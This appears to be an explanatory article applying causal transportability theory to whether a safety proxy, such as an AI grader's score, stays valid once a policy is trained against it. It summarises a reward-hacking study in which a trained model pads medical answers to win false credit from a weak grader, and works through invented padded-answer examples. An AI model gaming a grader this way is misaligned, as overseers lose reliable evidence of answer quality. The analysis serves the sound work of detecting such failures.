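# When a safety proxy validated on test data can be trusted on a trained policy's own behaviour

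## Proxies, trained policies and the idea of transport

A safety proxy is a measurable score that stands in for something people want from an AI system but cannot practically measure on every output, such as medical accuracy or the absence of harm. Developers usually check the score against human judgement on a batch of test outputs, then rely on it to train, select or monitor a model. But training changes what the model produces, so the agreement they found on the test batch may not hold for later outputs. The theory of transportability addresses the general problem of when a finding from one setting still applies in another. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed it in the early 2010s with medical and social experiments in mind.

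*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked one such score through training at the data company Scale AI. Each medical question had a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer against the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. This grader looked serviceable on test outputs. When compared with medical experts on 3,220 pass/fail judgements of answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, it reached a macro-F1 of 76.3 (an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight), while the best frontier model tested reached 80.9.

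Then they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to raise the grader's score. The score climbed, and the answers grew to 4.1 times their former length. Three stronger models that played no part in the training graded the same answers against the same rubrics, and their scores rose much less and then levelled off. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share, by rubric weight, that all three stronger models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the trained model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

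A better grader helped a lot. When GPT-OSS-120B, which had scored 80.2 macro-F1 against the experts, supplied the reward, the share of false new credit stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. It remained tolerably reliable during training while the weaker grader did not, though their scores on the test outputs differed by only about four points. (The gap was wider on the untrained model's own answers, where the better grader agreed with the panel 92.1% of the time and the weaker one 82.9%.) Even with the better grader, training did not produce better answers overall. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not, because the rubric rewarded completeness and barely penalised padding or error. The grader was a proxy for the rubric, the rubric was a proxy for a good answer, and training weakened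 both links. The panel is also a proxy, and Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against experts only on the GPT-4 answers, not on the long answers the trained model came to write.

The *goal*, G, is what the designers want, here a good medical answer. The *proxy*, M, is the grader's score. The *policy*, π, is the rule that produces an output or action A in a context X; here it is the model, which writes an answer to a question. The *validated distribution* consists of the contexts and outputs on which someone compared M with G, in the proportions in which they occurred; here these are the GPT-4 answers with expert labels. The *policy-induced distribution* consists of the contexts and outputs that arise when a given policy runs, so it changes whenever the policy changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, calls the resulting problem in models that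 learn to predict human preferences the "reward-model generalization gap". This gap is the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on responses like those in its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's responses. Testing on held-back comparisons from the original data does not measure the gap, because those comparisons also come from the old distribution.

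### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the short wording.

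As a forecast about any particular proxy the adage is not much use, because the goal often goes on improving after the measure has gone bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ, and model optimisation as keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, which then rises without limit. Suppose G and ξ are jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c, and G has the larger variance. Then for large m

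E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, the goal rises by three quarters of a point for every point on the threshold. As the threshold rises, the correlation between M and G among the surviving cases shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case, in which the measure is no longer informative but raising it still raises the goal. In another of their examples, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian, and large discrepancies go together with small values of the goal. In that example, the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. The outcome depends on how G and ξ behave together in extreme cases, and a validation sample of ordinary outputs contains hardly any of those.

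Something similar holds for gentle optimisation. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) takes a fixed pool of human-rated texts and reweights it towards high proxy scores. It measures the shift by d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small d, the gain in human ratings is roughly the sum of a term in √d and a term in d. The ordinary correlation between proxy and ratings determines the size of the √d term. The d term depends on the ratings of texts whose proxy scores are far from average, with a correction for skew in the scores, so two proxies with the same correlation can produce different gains in human ratings as optimisation strengthens. The paper makes forecasts only up to d = 0.10. When Choi and colleagues trained an actual model, its gain,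 measured by a separate reward model, was about half of what the idealised reweighting gives at the same d.

These results start from a fixed population of cases and reweight it. A trained policy may also write things that no one in the pool wrote, and other parts of the setting may change too. Stating which parts have changed and which have not requires a notation for mechanisms.

### Causal diagrams

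A causal diagram shows how the data came about, which *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* calls the data-generating process. Each variable is a node. The arrows into a variable represent the mechanism that sets its value, as a function of the variables at the tails of those arrows and background factors outside the diagram. Missing arrows are stronger assumptions than drawn ones. If no arrow runs from Z to Y, changing Z while Y's direct causes and background factors stay constant does not change Y.

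Suppose a treatment X affects recovery Y (X → Y). A person's age Z also affects recovery (Z → Y), and older people seek treatment more often (Z → X). Statistical association travels along paths whichever way the arrows point, so treatment and recovery are associated partly through X → Y and partly through X ← Z → Y. Looking only at people of one age blocks the path through age and leaves the treatment's own path open.

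A path on which two arrows meet head to head behaves in the opposite way. The variable where they meet is a common effect, or *collider*, and the path is closed until someone conditions on that variable. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two coin tosses, where neither result gives any information about the other. Now suppose a witness reports that at least one coin landed tails. If the first coin shows heads, the second must be tails, so the two results are linked once the report is known. Conditioning need not involve any statistics. *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies* counts restriction, which means including some cases and leaving out others, as a form of conditioning alongside stratification and regression adjustment. A developer who keeps only a model's highest-scoring outputs is restricting on a common effect, because real quality and grader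 error both raise the score. Quality and error are therefore linked among the outputs that are kept, and any poor answer among them was kept because grader error raised its score.

The general rule is called *d-separation*. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a member of the set that is not a collider on that path, or a collider that is outside the set and has no descendant in the set. When the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set.

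The last piece of notation, do(x), denotes an imposed action. P(y|x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happened to take treatment x, while P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if everyone received x, as in one arm of a randomised trial. In the diagram, do(x) erases the arrows into X, sets X to the constant x and leaves every other mechanism alone. The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose 70% of a city's people are young and 30% are old. The treatment cures 80% of the young and 40% of the old, but only 20% of the young seek it out, compared with 60% of the old. It would cure 68% of people if everyone received it, but it cures only 57.5% of those who seek it out, because most of them are old.

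Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the *do* operator. One rule lets you add or drop an observation, another lets you exchange an action for an observation, and the third lets you add or drop an action. Each applies only if the diagram, with certain arrows erased, shows the independence that the rule requires.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, applied these tools to an old problem in experimental science, whether a result holds outside the study that produced it. They found that the literature mostly listed "threats", or things that might go wrong, and remarked that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They wanted researchers to state licences, explicit conditions that permit the transfer if they are true.

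Suppose one causal diagram fits both the study population, Π, and the population where someone wants to use the result, Π∗. Wherever a mechanism might differ between them, either in its function or in the distribution of its background factors, the analyst adds a selection node S with an arrow into the variable which that mechanism sets. Moving from Π to Π∗ then amounts to changing the value of S, and the resulting graph is called a *selection diagram*. Leaving out a selection node is a stronger assumption than adding one, because it asserts that the mechanism is the same in both populations. A selection node only allows for a difference, so an analyst who adds one to every variable has not claimed that any mechanism is shared and cannot carry any result over to Π∗.

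A causal quantity is *transportable* from Π to Π∗ if its value in Π∗ can be uniquely computed from the observational and experimental data in Π and the observational data in Π∗, in any pair of models that fits the selection diagram. If two pairs of models fit the same diagram and data but give different values in Π∗, the quantity is not transportable, and more data of the same kinds will never settle its value. To show that a quantity is transportable using the do-calculus, the analyst conditions it on S and tries to rewrite the expression until S appears only in terms without a do. Those terms are estimated from observation in the target, and the others from the original study.

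### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim's recurring example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y in each age group Z. (Here X is the treatment, not the context in which a policy acts.) They want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where the population is older.

Let the cities differ in their age distribution and in nothing else that bears on the outcome, so that the only selection node points at Z. Write P∗ for probabilities in New York and s∗ for the value of S that stands for New York. Then

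P∗(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), s∗)

= Σ_z P(y|do(x), z, s∗) · P(z|do(x), s∗)

= Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) · P∗(z).

The second line splits the population by age. In the third line, S drops out of the first factor because age and treatment together block every path from S to the outcome, and do(x) drops out of the other factor because a treatment does not change anyone's age. The result is an average of the age-specific effects from the Los Angeles trial, weighted by New York's age distribution. With the earlier invented figures, and if New York is 40% young and 60% old, the treatment would cure 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%. The Los Angeles figure of 68% would overstate the effect in New York by twelve percentage points.

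Demographers have done this reweighting for a century, but whether it is valid depends on what Z stands for. Suppose the trial recorded scores on a language test instead of age. Age influences the score, but the score does not influence treatment or recovery. In Los Angeles, the young all score low and the old all score high, so the trial shows 80% recovery among low scorers and 40% among high scorers. In New York, only test scores are available, with 40% low and 60% high. These are the same numbers as in the age example, so the same formula gives 56%, but that may not be New York's recovery rate.

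That may be right. If New York is older and the test tracks age there just as it does in Los Angeles, the selection node points at age and 56% is the answer. But the two cities might have the same mix of ages, with New Yorkers simply picking up their language skills younger. In that case the node points at language skill, which has no effect on recovery, and the proper formula is

P∗(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x)),

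which gives 68%, with no adjustment at all. Reweighting fails here because a high score has a different meaning in New York. Half of the city's high scorers are old and half are young, so the treatment would cure 60% of them and not the 40% that the trial found. An effect specific to a test score does not travel the way an effect specific to age does.

Assuming that the test score tracks age perfectly keeps the arithmetic simple. If it tracks age only loosely and New York's population really is older, neither formula is exact, because age is unmeasured and holding the test score fixed does not block the path S → age → Y.

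*Direct transport* means that the quantity is the same in both populations. If the cities differ only in who tends to seek treatment, S points only at X, and the trial's effect holds unchanged in New York because randomisation had already overridden people's habits. *Trivial transport* means that the quantity can be estimated from observations of the target population alone. If the diagram is X → Y ← S and no hidden cause affects both X and Y, the effect in New York is the observed frequency P∗(y|x). If a hidden cause does affect both, the effect is not transportable at all, and *External Validity and Transportability*, an earlier and shorter paper by Pearl and Bareinboim, gives this as the smallest diagram where that happens.

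An *S-admissible set* is a set of variables that, together with the treatment X, blocks every path from S to the outcome Y once the analyst has erased the arrows into X. Age is S-admissible when the cities differ in age. When they differ only in how people acquire language skills, the empty set is S-admissible, so the effect transports directly. If all the variables in the set are measured before treatment, the weighting formula applies. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* advises epidemiologists to recalibrate to the target's distribution of Z if conditioning on Z blocks the open paths from S to the outcome, and to carry the estimate over unchanged if there are no open paths. The simple weighting fails when Z lies between the treatment and the outcome, as a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial does. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) gives the formula for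 that case alongside the other two.

### What the data cannot settle

Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one. In the language-test example, both causal explanations fit the same Los Angeles results and New York scores, but the correct answers differ by twelve points. More generally, the age diagram can generate every joint distribution of treatment, outcome and Z that the language-skill diagram can. They also draw two selection diagrams that no statistics from either population can tell apart, although only one of them permits transport. A larger sample does not help, because whether transport is justified depends on which mechanism differs, and that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the distributions being compared.

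One objection is that someone who already knew which mechanisms differ between two cities would have little need of a diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim grant that their method takes more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram does, but reply that any attempt to justify a transfer needs that knowledge, whether or not anyone writes it down. The reply seems fair, though limited. A diagram at least shows which knowledge is missing, and sometimes that knowledge is easy to get. For example, a survey of New Yorkers' ages would settle the language-test puzzle. But if an analyst leaves out a selection node by mistake, neither the diagram nor the formula will reveal the error.

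When a diagram rules out transport, the old result may still hold in the new setting, but the available data cannot be used to establish this without stronger assumptions. The theory is a worst-case analysis, in which every variable might change the size of the effect. Analysts who are willing to assume more, for instance that certain influences add up, can justify more transfers.

Few studies have used these methods to answer practical questions. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2024 for *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* (2025) and found 64 studies that carried a numerical estimate from one population to another. Only 20 addressed an applied question, while the other 44 mainly developed methods. In nine of the 20, the target population had the complete treatment and outcome data needed to check a transported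 estimate against one made directly in that population.

AI papers have mostly recommended the idea of transport rather than applied it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. If a vector makes GPT-4 more honest on one set of prompts, the paper treats whether it will also work on other prompts, on other models or in deployment as a question of transport. It observes that interpretability research has largely not used the tools for answering such questions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), which is about how far benchmark results support broader claims, points out that transportability theory gives stronger results for a narrower class of claims. When a claim about a new setting is causal, it advises auditors to apply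 the causal conditions rather than settle for general evidence of robustness. The claim that a proxy will still track its goal after a policy has trained against it is causal in this sense, because training intervenes on the mechanism that produces the outputs.

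## What a selection diagram says about a trained policy

In the diagram for a trained policy, the question X influences the answer A (X → A). Both influence the grader's score M (X → M and A → M) and the answer's quality G (X → G and A → G). No arrow joins M and G, because a grade does not make an answer better and the grader's only inputs are the question and the answer. The two settings are the validated distribution, which came from an old policy π₀, and the distribution that a newly trained policy π′ induces. Training changes how the policy produces answers, so a selection node S points at A. In this base diagram S points at nothing else, which encodes the assumption that the questions, the grader and the standard for a good answer have stayed the same.

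Under these assumptions P(G|X,A), the probability that a given answer to a given question is good, is the same whether the old or the new policy wrote the answer. Two paths connect S to G. Conditioning on A blocks the first, S → A → G. It also opens the second, S → A ← X → G, because two arrows meet at A, but conditioning on X blocks that path again.

Developers usually estimate a different quantity, P(G|M), the probability that an answer with a given score is good. This probability generally does not carry over to the new policy. Many different answers can get the same score, so the path S → A → G stays open when only M is fixed, and the new policy may write a different mix of answers at each score.

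Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024) give an example of this failure in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*. They let a label depend on a list of yes/no features, each with its own weight, and keep that dependence identical in every setting. Then they replace the features with a count of how many are present. Among cases with a count of one, the average label depends on which feature tends to be present, so in a new setting it can fall anywhere between the values for the weakest and strongest features. A grader's score condenses an answer in much the same way. The problem can arise even when the prompts are identical, which is why *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper about language models that grade other models, distinguishes it from ordinary distribution shift.

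P(G|M) can still carry over in special cases. If the output affects the goal only through the score, so that A → M → G replaces A → G, then holding M and X fixed makes G independent of S. (Holding M fixed is enough if the context also acts only through the score.) Some drug trials rely on this assumption, with a laboratory measurement as M, but it makes little sense for a grader, who scores the answer after the policy has written it. P(G|M) also carries over if the score captures everything in the question and answer that bears on the goal, as the count does when all the features have equal weight. The arrows do not show whether this condition holds, because it depends on the sizes of the effects. It must also hold for every answer the new policy writes, including kinds that nobody has checked by hand.

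Relying on P(G|X,A) would be safer, but nobody can tabulate it because two long answers are almost never identical. Estimating the quality of each answer takes a model that generalises across answers, and that model is another proxy. Developers therefore condense the answer into a score and lose the guarantee.

### Hidden causes in the validation data

Even P(G|X,A) does not carry over if something unrecorded influenced both the validated answers and their quality. Suppose doctors wrote those answers after seeing each patient's chart, which is not included in the question. Half the patients have a mild illness, for which "stay at home" is good advice, and half have a serious one, for which it is bad. The doctors give this advice to 90% of the mild cases and 10% of the serious ones, so it is good in 90% of the records where it appears. A model that receives only the question and gives the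 same advice to everyone will give good advice half the time. In the diagram, the chart U has arrows to both A and G, and conditioning on A opens the path S → A ← U → G.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for systems that learn from records of other agents' choices. Hidden causes can bias the estimated reward of each action, and the learner cannot detect the bias until it tries the actions itself.

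Randomising the outputs restores the link. If a coin flip had decided which patients got the advice, the advice would have been good in 50% of the records, which is the success rate the model goes on to achieve. Samples from a language model come close to this, because the answer depends only on the prompt and the sampler's random draws. Developers can break the link again without noticing, for instance by omitting part of what the model saw from the record or by labelling only the answers that users kept.

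### When something other than the policy changes

The selection node can also point to the grader, the goal or the contexts. The table gives the result for each case, assuming no hidden causes.

| S points at | Example | Goal given X and A | Goal given M | What restores the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training changes the policy | Carries over | Generally fails | Reweighting the old labelled outputs, or labelling new ones |
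| M | A developer updates the grader | Carries over | Generally fails | Running the new grader on the old labelled outputs |
| G | Medical guidelines change | Fails | Fails | New labels |
| X | Different users ask different questions | Carries over | Generally fails | Reweighting to the new mix of questions |

A change in the grader is the easiest to fix, if someone kept the validated outputs and their labels. A change in the goal is the hardest, since no measurement can block an arrow directly from S to G. Several of these changes often happen at once. A company may train its model further, update the grader and open the product to new users in the same month, and the diagram then needs a selection node for each change. If a model grades its own outputs, the diagram needs at least two, since training changes both how the model writes and how it grades.

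### A trained policy as a soft intervention

The operator do(a) would make the policy give one fixed answer to every question. Training instead replaces one rule for choosing answers with another. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, extend the theory to such cases. A soft intervention sets a variable by a new rule that may respond to other observed variables, either with certainty or by drawing from a probability distribution. A language model that samples its answers is of the random kind. Their central theorem reduces the effect of a soft intervention to the effect of a constant one. For the base diagram it gives

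P∗(g; π′) = Σ_{x,a} P∗(g, x | do(a)) · π′(a|x)

= Σ_{x,a} P(g|x,a) · P∗(x) · π′(a|x).

The first factor comes from the validation data, and the middle factor is the mix of questions in the new setting. The developer knows the last factor because it is the new policy itself.

Correa and Bareinboim prove that the left-hand side is transportable if and only if P∗(g, x | do(a)) is. This is a stronger condition than transportability of a constant action's effect on the goal, because the effect of a policy that responds to context depends on the joint distribution of the goal and the context. They give an example diagram in which the effect of setting a variable to a constant is transportable, but the effect of a policy that sets the same variable in response to two others is not.

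Their necessary and sufficient condition works as follows. Take all the variables that influence the outcome under the new policy and set aside those that the policy itself determines. Sort the rest into groups, putting variables together when a chain of hidden common causes links them. The effect is transportable exactly when every group has some data source that meets three requirements:

- every mechanism in the group works there as it does in the target setting;
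- nobody intervened on the group's variables there;
- hidden causes do not tie the group to other variables in a way that prevents the analyst from working out its behaviour separately.

One of their examples is a hospital that wants to predict survival under a new two-stage treatment protocol. At a second hospital, patients develop a secondary condition as they do at the first, but the mechanism behind survival may differ. At a third, the mechanism behind survival is the same, but the one behind the secondary condition may differ. Neither hospital's trial is enough by itself, so the formula takes the frequency of the secondary condition from the second hospital, survival from the third, and the treatment probabilities from the protocol.

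In the base diagram, X and G form separate groups and the new policy determines A. The validation data meet all three requirements for G, so the policy's true success rate is transportable. If doctors who saw the charts wrote the validated answers, the chart links G to A, and the third requirement fails. Randomising the answers removes this link. The calculation does not use the proxy M, because M does not influence G. Developers need M only because they cannot estimate P(g|x,a) for every possible text.

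### How large the error can be

A developer who relies on the score anyway can still work out what determines the error. Let f(M) be the average of G among validated outputs with score M. This is a calibrated proxy, since its predictions are right on average at every score in the validated distribution. Write E₀ for an average over that distribution, and define

ε(X,A) = E[G|X,A] − f(M),

w(X,A) = π′(A|X) / π₀(A|X).

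The calibration residual ε is the amount by which the proxy understates a particular answer. The density ratio w is how many times likelier the new policy is to write it. (If the grader is itself random, f(M) in the first line stands for its average over repeated gradings of the same answer.) The average error under the new policy is then

E_π′[G − f(M)] = E_π′[ε]

= E₀[w · ε]

= Cov₀(w, ε) + E₀[w] · E₀[ε]

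= Cov₀(w, ε).

The first line needs P(G|X,A) and the grader to be the same in both settings, which the base diagram asserts. The second needs overlap, so that reweighting the old outputs can reproduce the new ones. The last term of the third line vanishes because calibration makes E₀[ε] zero. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of w is the chi-squared divergence χ², so

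|E_π′[G − f(M)]| ≤ √χ² · SD₀(ε).

The error therefore depends on whether training moves the policy towards answers that the proxy overrates. If w depends only on the score, the policy can move a long way without error, because ε averages to zero at each score. Choi and colleagues met this condition by reweighting a fixed pool of texts by their proxy scores. Error arises when training changes the mix of answers that share a score. Researchers have used a related bound, based on the correlation between the proxy and the goal, to limit how far policies move in simulated traffic, pandemic and glucose control.

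In an invented example of how bad this can get, sound outputs score 9 and meet the goal, weak outputs score 3 and fail, and padded outputs, which only look thorough, score 9 but fail.

| Output | Score | Meets goal | Share before | Share after | w | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Weak | 3 | No | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Padded | 9 | No | 0.02 | 0.65 | 32.5 | −0.97 |

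Before training, the correlation between the score and the goal is 0.96. Of the outputs that score 9, 97% are sound (0.60 out of 0.62). Training then raises the mean score from 6.72 to 8.70. Since 95% of the new outputs score 9, the calibrated proxy predicts a success rate of 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92. The actual rate is 0.30, half the rate before training, and the correlation falls to 0.15.

The covariance formula gives the exact gap. Sound outputs contribute 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.03, or about 0.01, and padded outputs contribute 0.02 × 32.5 × (−0.97), or about −0.63, for a total of −0.62. The bound on its size is only slightly larger, at 0.63, which is the square root of χ² (√20.3 ≈ 4.5) times the standard deviation of ε (0.139). In this example, training has therefore moved the policy in nearly the worst direction for a shift of that size.

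### Overlap

If the old policy had never written a padded answer, w would have a zero in its denominator. Neither the reweighting nor the bound would then apply, and the validation data would contain no information about padded answers. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, so overlap usually holds in theory, but a finite validation set can still miss padded answers. If they make up 2% of outputs, a validation set of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. In that case, the score would look like a perfect predictor, and the measured residuals and the bound the developer computed from them would all be zero.

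Large ratios make the reweighted estimate imprecise even when the rare cases do appear. By a common rule of thumb, reweighting n validated outputs to a new policy gives about as much information as n/(1 + χ²) fresh outputs from that policy. In the example, a thousand labelled outputs would be equivalent to about 47 fresh ones. Labelling a few hundred of the new policy's own outputs would take less work and would expose the problem immediately.

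The answers behind the scores must overlap, not just the scores. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim require every value of a summary to occur in each of the original settings, which can be confirmed from the data. In the example, scores of 3 and 9 both occur before and after training, but this doesn't show that the answers behind them overlap.

A narrow validation set can also look better than a broad one. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) explains a similar paradox in experiments on people. A trial with very similar participants can seem more robust because the treatment affects them all alike, but it supports conclusions about fewer populations, and its results are biased when the target population includes people unlike any of the participants. Similarly, a proxy may have a high correlation on a validation set of tidy, ordinary answers because those answers are so alike.

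### Bounds when no single answer exists

When a quantity is not transportable, the data and the diagram may still limit its range. Suppose someone monitoring the three-output policy sees only its scores, 95% of which are 9. The base diagram allows any mix of sound and padded answers among the outputs that score 9, so the success rate could be anything from 0 to 0.95. If a spot check establishes that 60% to 70% of all outputs are padded, the success rate must be between 0.25 and 0.35.

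Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024) turn this into a general method in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. They call a quantity partially transportable if the original data and the selection diagram yield an upper limit that holds in every target setting compatible with them. To find the limit, they replace the unknown hidden causes with a finite list of response types. For example, if a yes/no variable Y depends on a yes/no variable X, hidden causes can only make Y always no, always yes, the same as X or the opposite of X. An optimiser then searches for the proportions of these types that give the worst result while still reproducing the original data and keeping unmarked mechanisms the same. The limit is tight, meaning some compatible model attains it. For larger problems, they use neural networks in place of the list.

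The motivating example is a classifier with error rates of 1% and 4% in the two original settings and 49% in the target. It relied on a variable that tracked a hidden influence on the label almost perfectly in the original settings but was noise in the target. A classifier that used only the label's direct causes had 20% error in all three settings. The best classifier used an effect of the label whose mechanism stayed the same, and its error was 3% and 5% in the original settings and 4% in the target. Success in two settings was therefore no evidence of success in a third, and using only causes would have excluded a good predictor.

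Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, object more broadly that the classical theory gives only a yes or no for each question, and doesn't help when the answer is no or when nobody has yet collected data in the target setting. Their method uses assumptions about which mechanisms may shift and how far, and returns an interval. On simulated systems and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when the assumed limit was large enough to cover the actual shift. The general interval was sometimes too wide to be informative, and only a version that assumed the direction of the shift remained useful. Someone has to choose the limit in advance, which is hard for a policy that is still training.

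*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds that each mechanism that does not transport must be learned from new data in the target setting. Each of these mechanisms adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of target samples. A developer who knows that only one mechanism has changed can therefore need far fewer new labels than one who has to start from scratch.

### Removing the unstable mechanism

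Another response is to build a predictor that does not depend on what changes. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) consider a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so S points at aspirin use.

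A tool that uses both chest pain and aspirin will partly learn one hospital's prescribing habits. Holding either variable fixed opens the path from S through aspirin and smoking to cancer, so the only stable choice of inputs is no inputs at all. The paper's *surgery estimator* instead predicts as if someone had assigned each patient the aspirin use that the record shows:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

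The prescribing mechanism does not appear on the right-hand side, so differences in prescribing cannot affect the prediction, which still uses information about how aspirin dulls pain. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns only stable estimators and finds one of this type whenever one exists. It also succeeds on some problems where no choice of inputs would give a stable predictor.

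The surgery estimator gives up some accuracy for stability. In the paper's simulations, ordinary regression was more accurate near the training conditions, but its error grew quickly further away. On real bike-rental data, where the diagram had to be guessed, the surgery estimator had the lowest average error in three of eight tests. In one of the others, its squared error was 54.8, against 46.7 for the best method.

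This approach is of limited use for the base diagram, because the unstable mechanism produces the whole output and surgery on A leads back to P(G|X,A), which is too detailed to estimate. It helps more if an output divides into parts and training changes only some of them. A developer could then, for example, remove the influence of answer length while keeping the content, but training is not restricted to changing length.

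### Does anyone know the diagram?

A common objection is that analysts do not have the causal diagram in practice. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025) say in *Transportability without Graphs* that analysts rarely know it. In a footnote to *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) suggest that algorithms might infer a missing diagram from data.

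They offer a test that does not need it. Suppose a randomised trial took place in one population, and ordinary health records exist for another. For any set of patient characteristics, their method checks whether outcomes depend on treatment in the same way in the trial and in the records. If so, the set probably accounts for both the differences between the populations and the reasons some patients received treatment. This inference assumes that the two kinds of bias do not happen to cancel out. The test also requires outcomes from the target population. For a proxy, these would be trusted labels on the new policy's outputs, and a developer who had those could check the proxy directly.

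Jalaldoust and Bareinboim have a test that needs no labels from the target. They prove that, when the diagram is unknown, the test should check whether the label depends on the summary in the same way across all the original settings. A developer could validate a proxy on several earlier policies and see whether the same score meant the same thing for each. This is worth doing because a difference would be a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence. If about 2% of each earlier policy's answers were padded, a given score would mean the same thing for all of them but would be misleading for a policy that padded 65% of its answers.

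The objection is weaker for AI systems than for epidemiology, because engineers built much of what the diagram describes. They know which text the policy received and which text the grader read, and they can usually find out who chose the validation outputs, so the arrows into A and M are documented. They may not know whether the goal has stayed the same, or whether something missing from the record influenced both the outputs and their quality, but these questions are specific enough to investigate.

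### Do selection diagrams rule out too much?

In *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019), Anders Huitfeldt raises a different objection, that the diagrams rule out transfers that common sense allows. He argues that if a trial in men finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease, the theory does not allow the finding to be extended to women without measuring every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes. He prefers to carry over the size of the effect, on a scale that reflects how the treatment works.

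His example is a trial of Russian roulette in Russia, in which 1% of the control group and 18% of the players die within a year. Norway's ordinary death rate is 0.5%. Carrying over the risk ratio of 18 predicts that 9% of Norwegian players would die, which is absurd for a six-chamber revolver. Carrying over the ratio of survival rates, about 5/6, predicts 17.1%. That ratio works because it is the share of empty chambers. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), for a ratio of this kind to stay stable across groups, one type of biological "switch" must account for everyone's response, and having the switch must be independent of a person's baseline risk.

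Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply with the same game in different cities. In Los Angeles 1% of the control group and 17.5% of the players die, and New York's ordinary death rate is 5%. A diagram with nothing but the game, death and a selection node pointing at death does rule out transfer, and they think it should, because it includes nothing about revolvers. They then add two causes of death, poor health and a loaded chamber, and assume that

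- only health differs between the cities;
- the two causes are independent;
- a player dies if either occurs.

The trial now implies that the game kills (17.5 − 1)/99, or one sixth, of those who would otherwise survive. In New York the death rate among players would be 5% plus one sixth of the remaining 95%, which is 20.8%.

Without the assumption that the game never saves anyone, the New York figure lies between 16.8% and 20.8%. A second trial can determine the figure without that assumption, and can sometimes show that the cities do not share the mechanism. Cinelli and Pearl also applied the model to real trials of vitamin A in children. They used results from Aceh in Indonesia to predict a survival rate of 96.7% among treated children in West Java, and the trial there found 96.8%. They warn that the method fails where many children die of causes that vitamin A cannot affect, because those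 deaths open a new path between the populations' differences and the outcome.

The two sides agree about the revolver. Huitfeldt is right that a bare diagram rules out some reasonable transfers, and Cinelli and Pearl are right that what it lacks is knowledge of the mechanism, which an analyst can write down and test. For example, a diagram with no arrow from homeopathy to heart disease in either sex would permit the transfer in Huitfeldt's first example. For proxies, the question is whether any mechanism is like the revolver, with a failure rate that stays constant from one setting to the next.

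The rate at which the grader gives bad outputs a high score can rise during training, because training a policy on a score makes it more likely to write the bad outputs that score well. In the three-output example, the rate rose from 5% (0.02 out of 0.40) to 93%. An analyst who assumed that it had stayed at 5%, and saw 95% of the new outputs score 9, would conclude that about 95% of them were sound, when only 30% were.

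## Surrogate endpoints in drug trials

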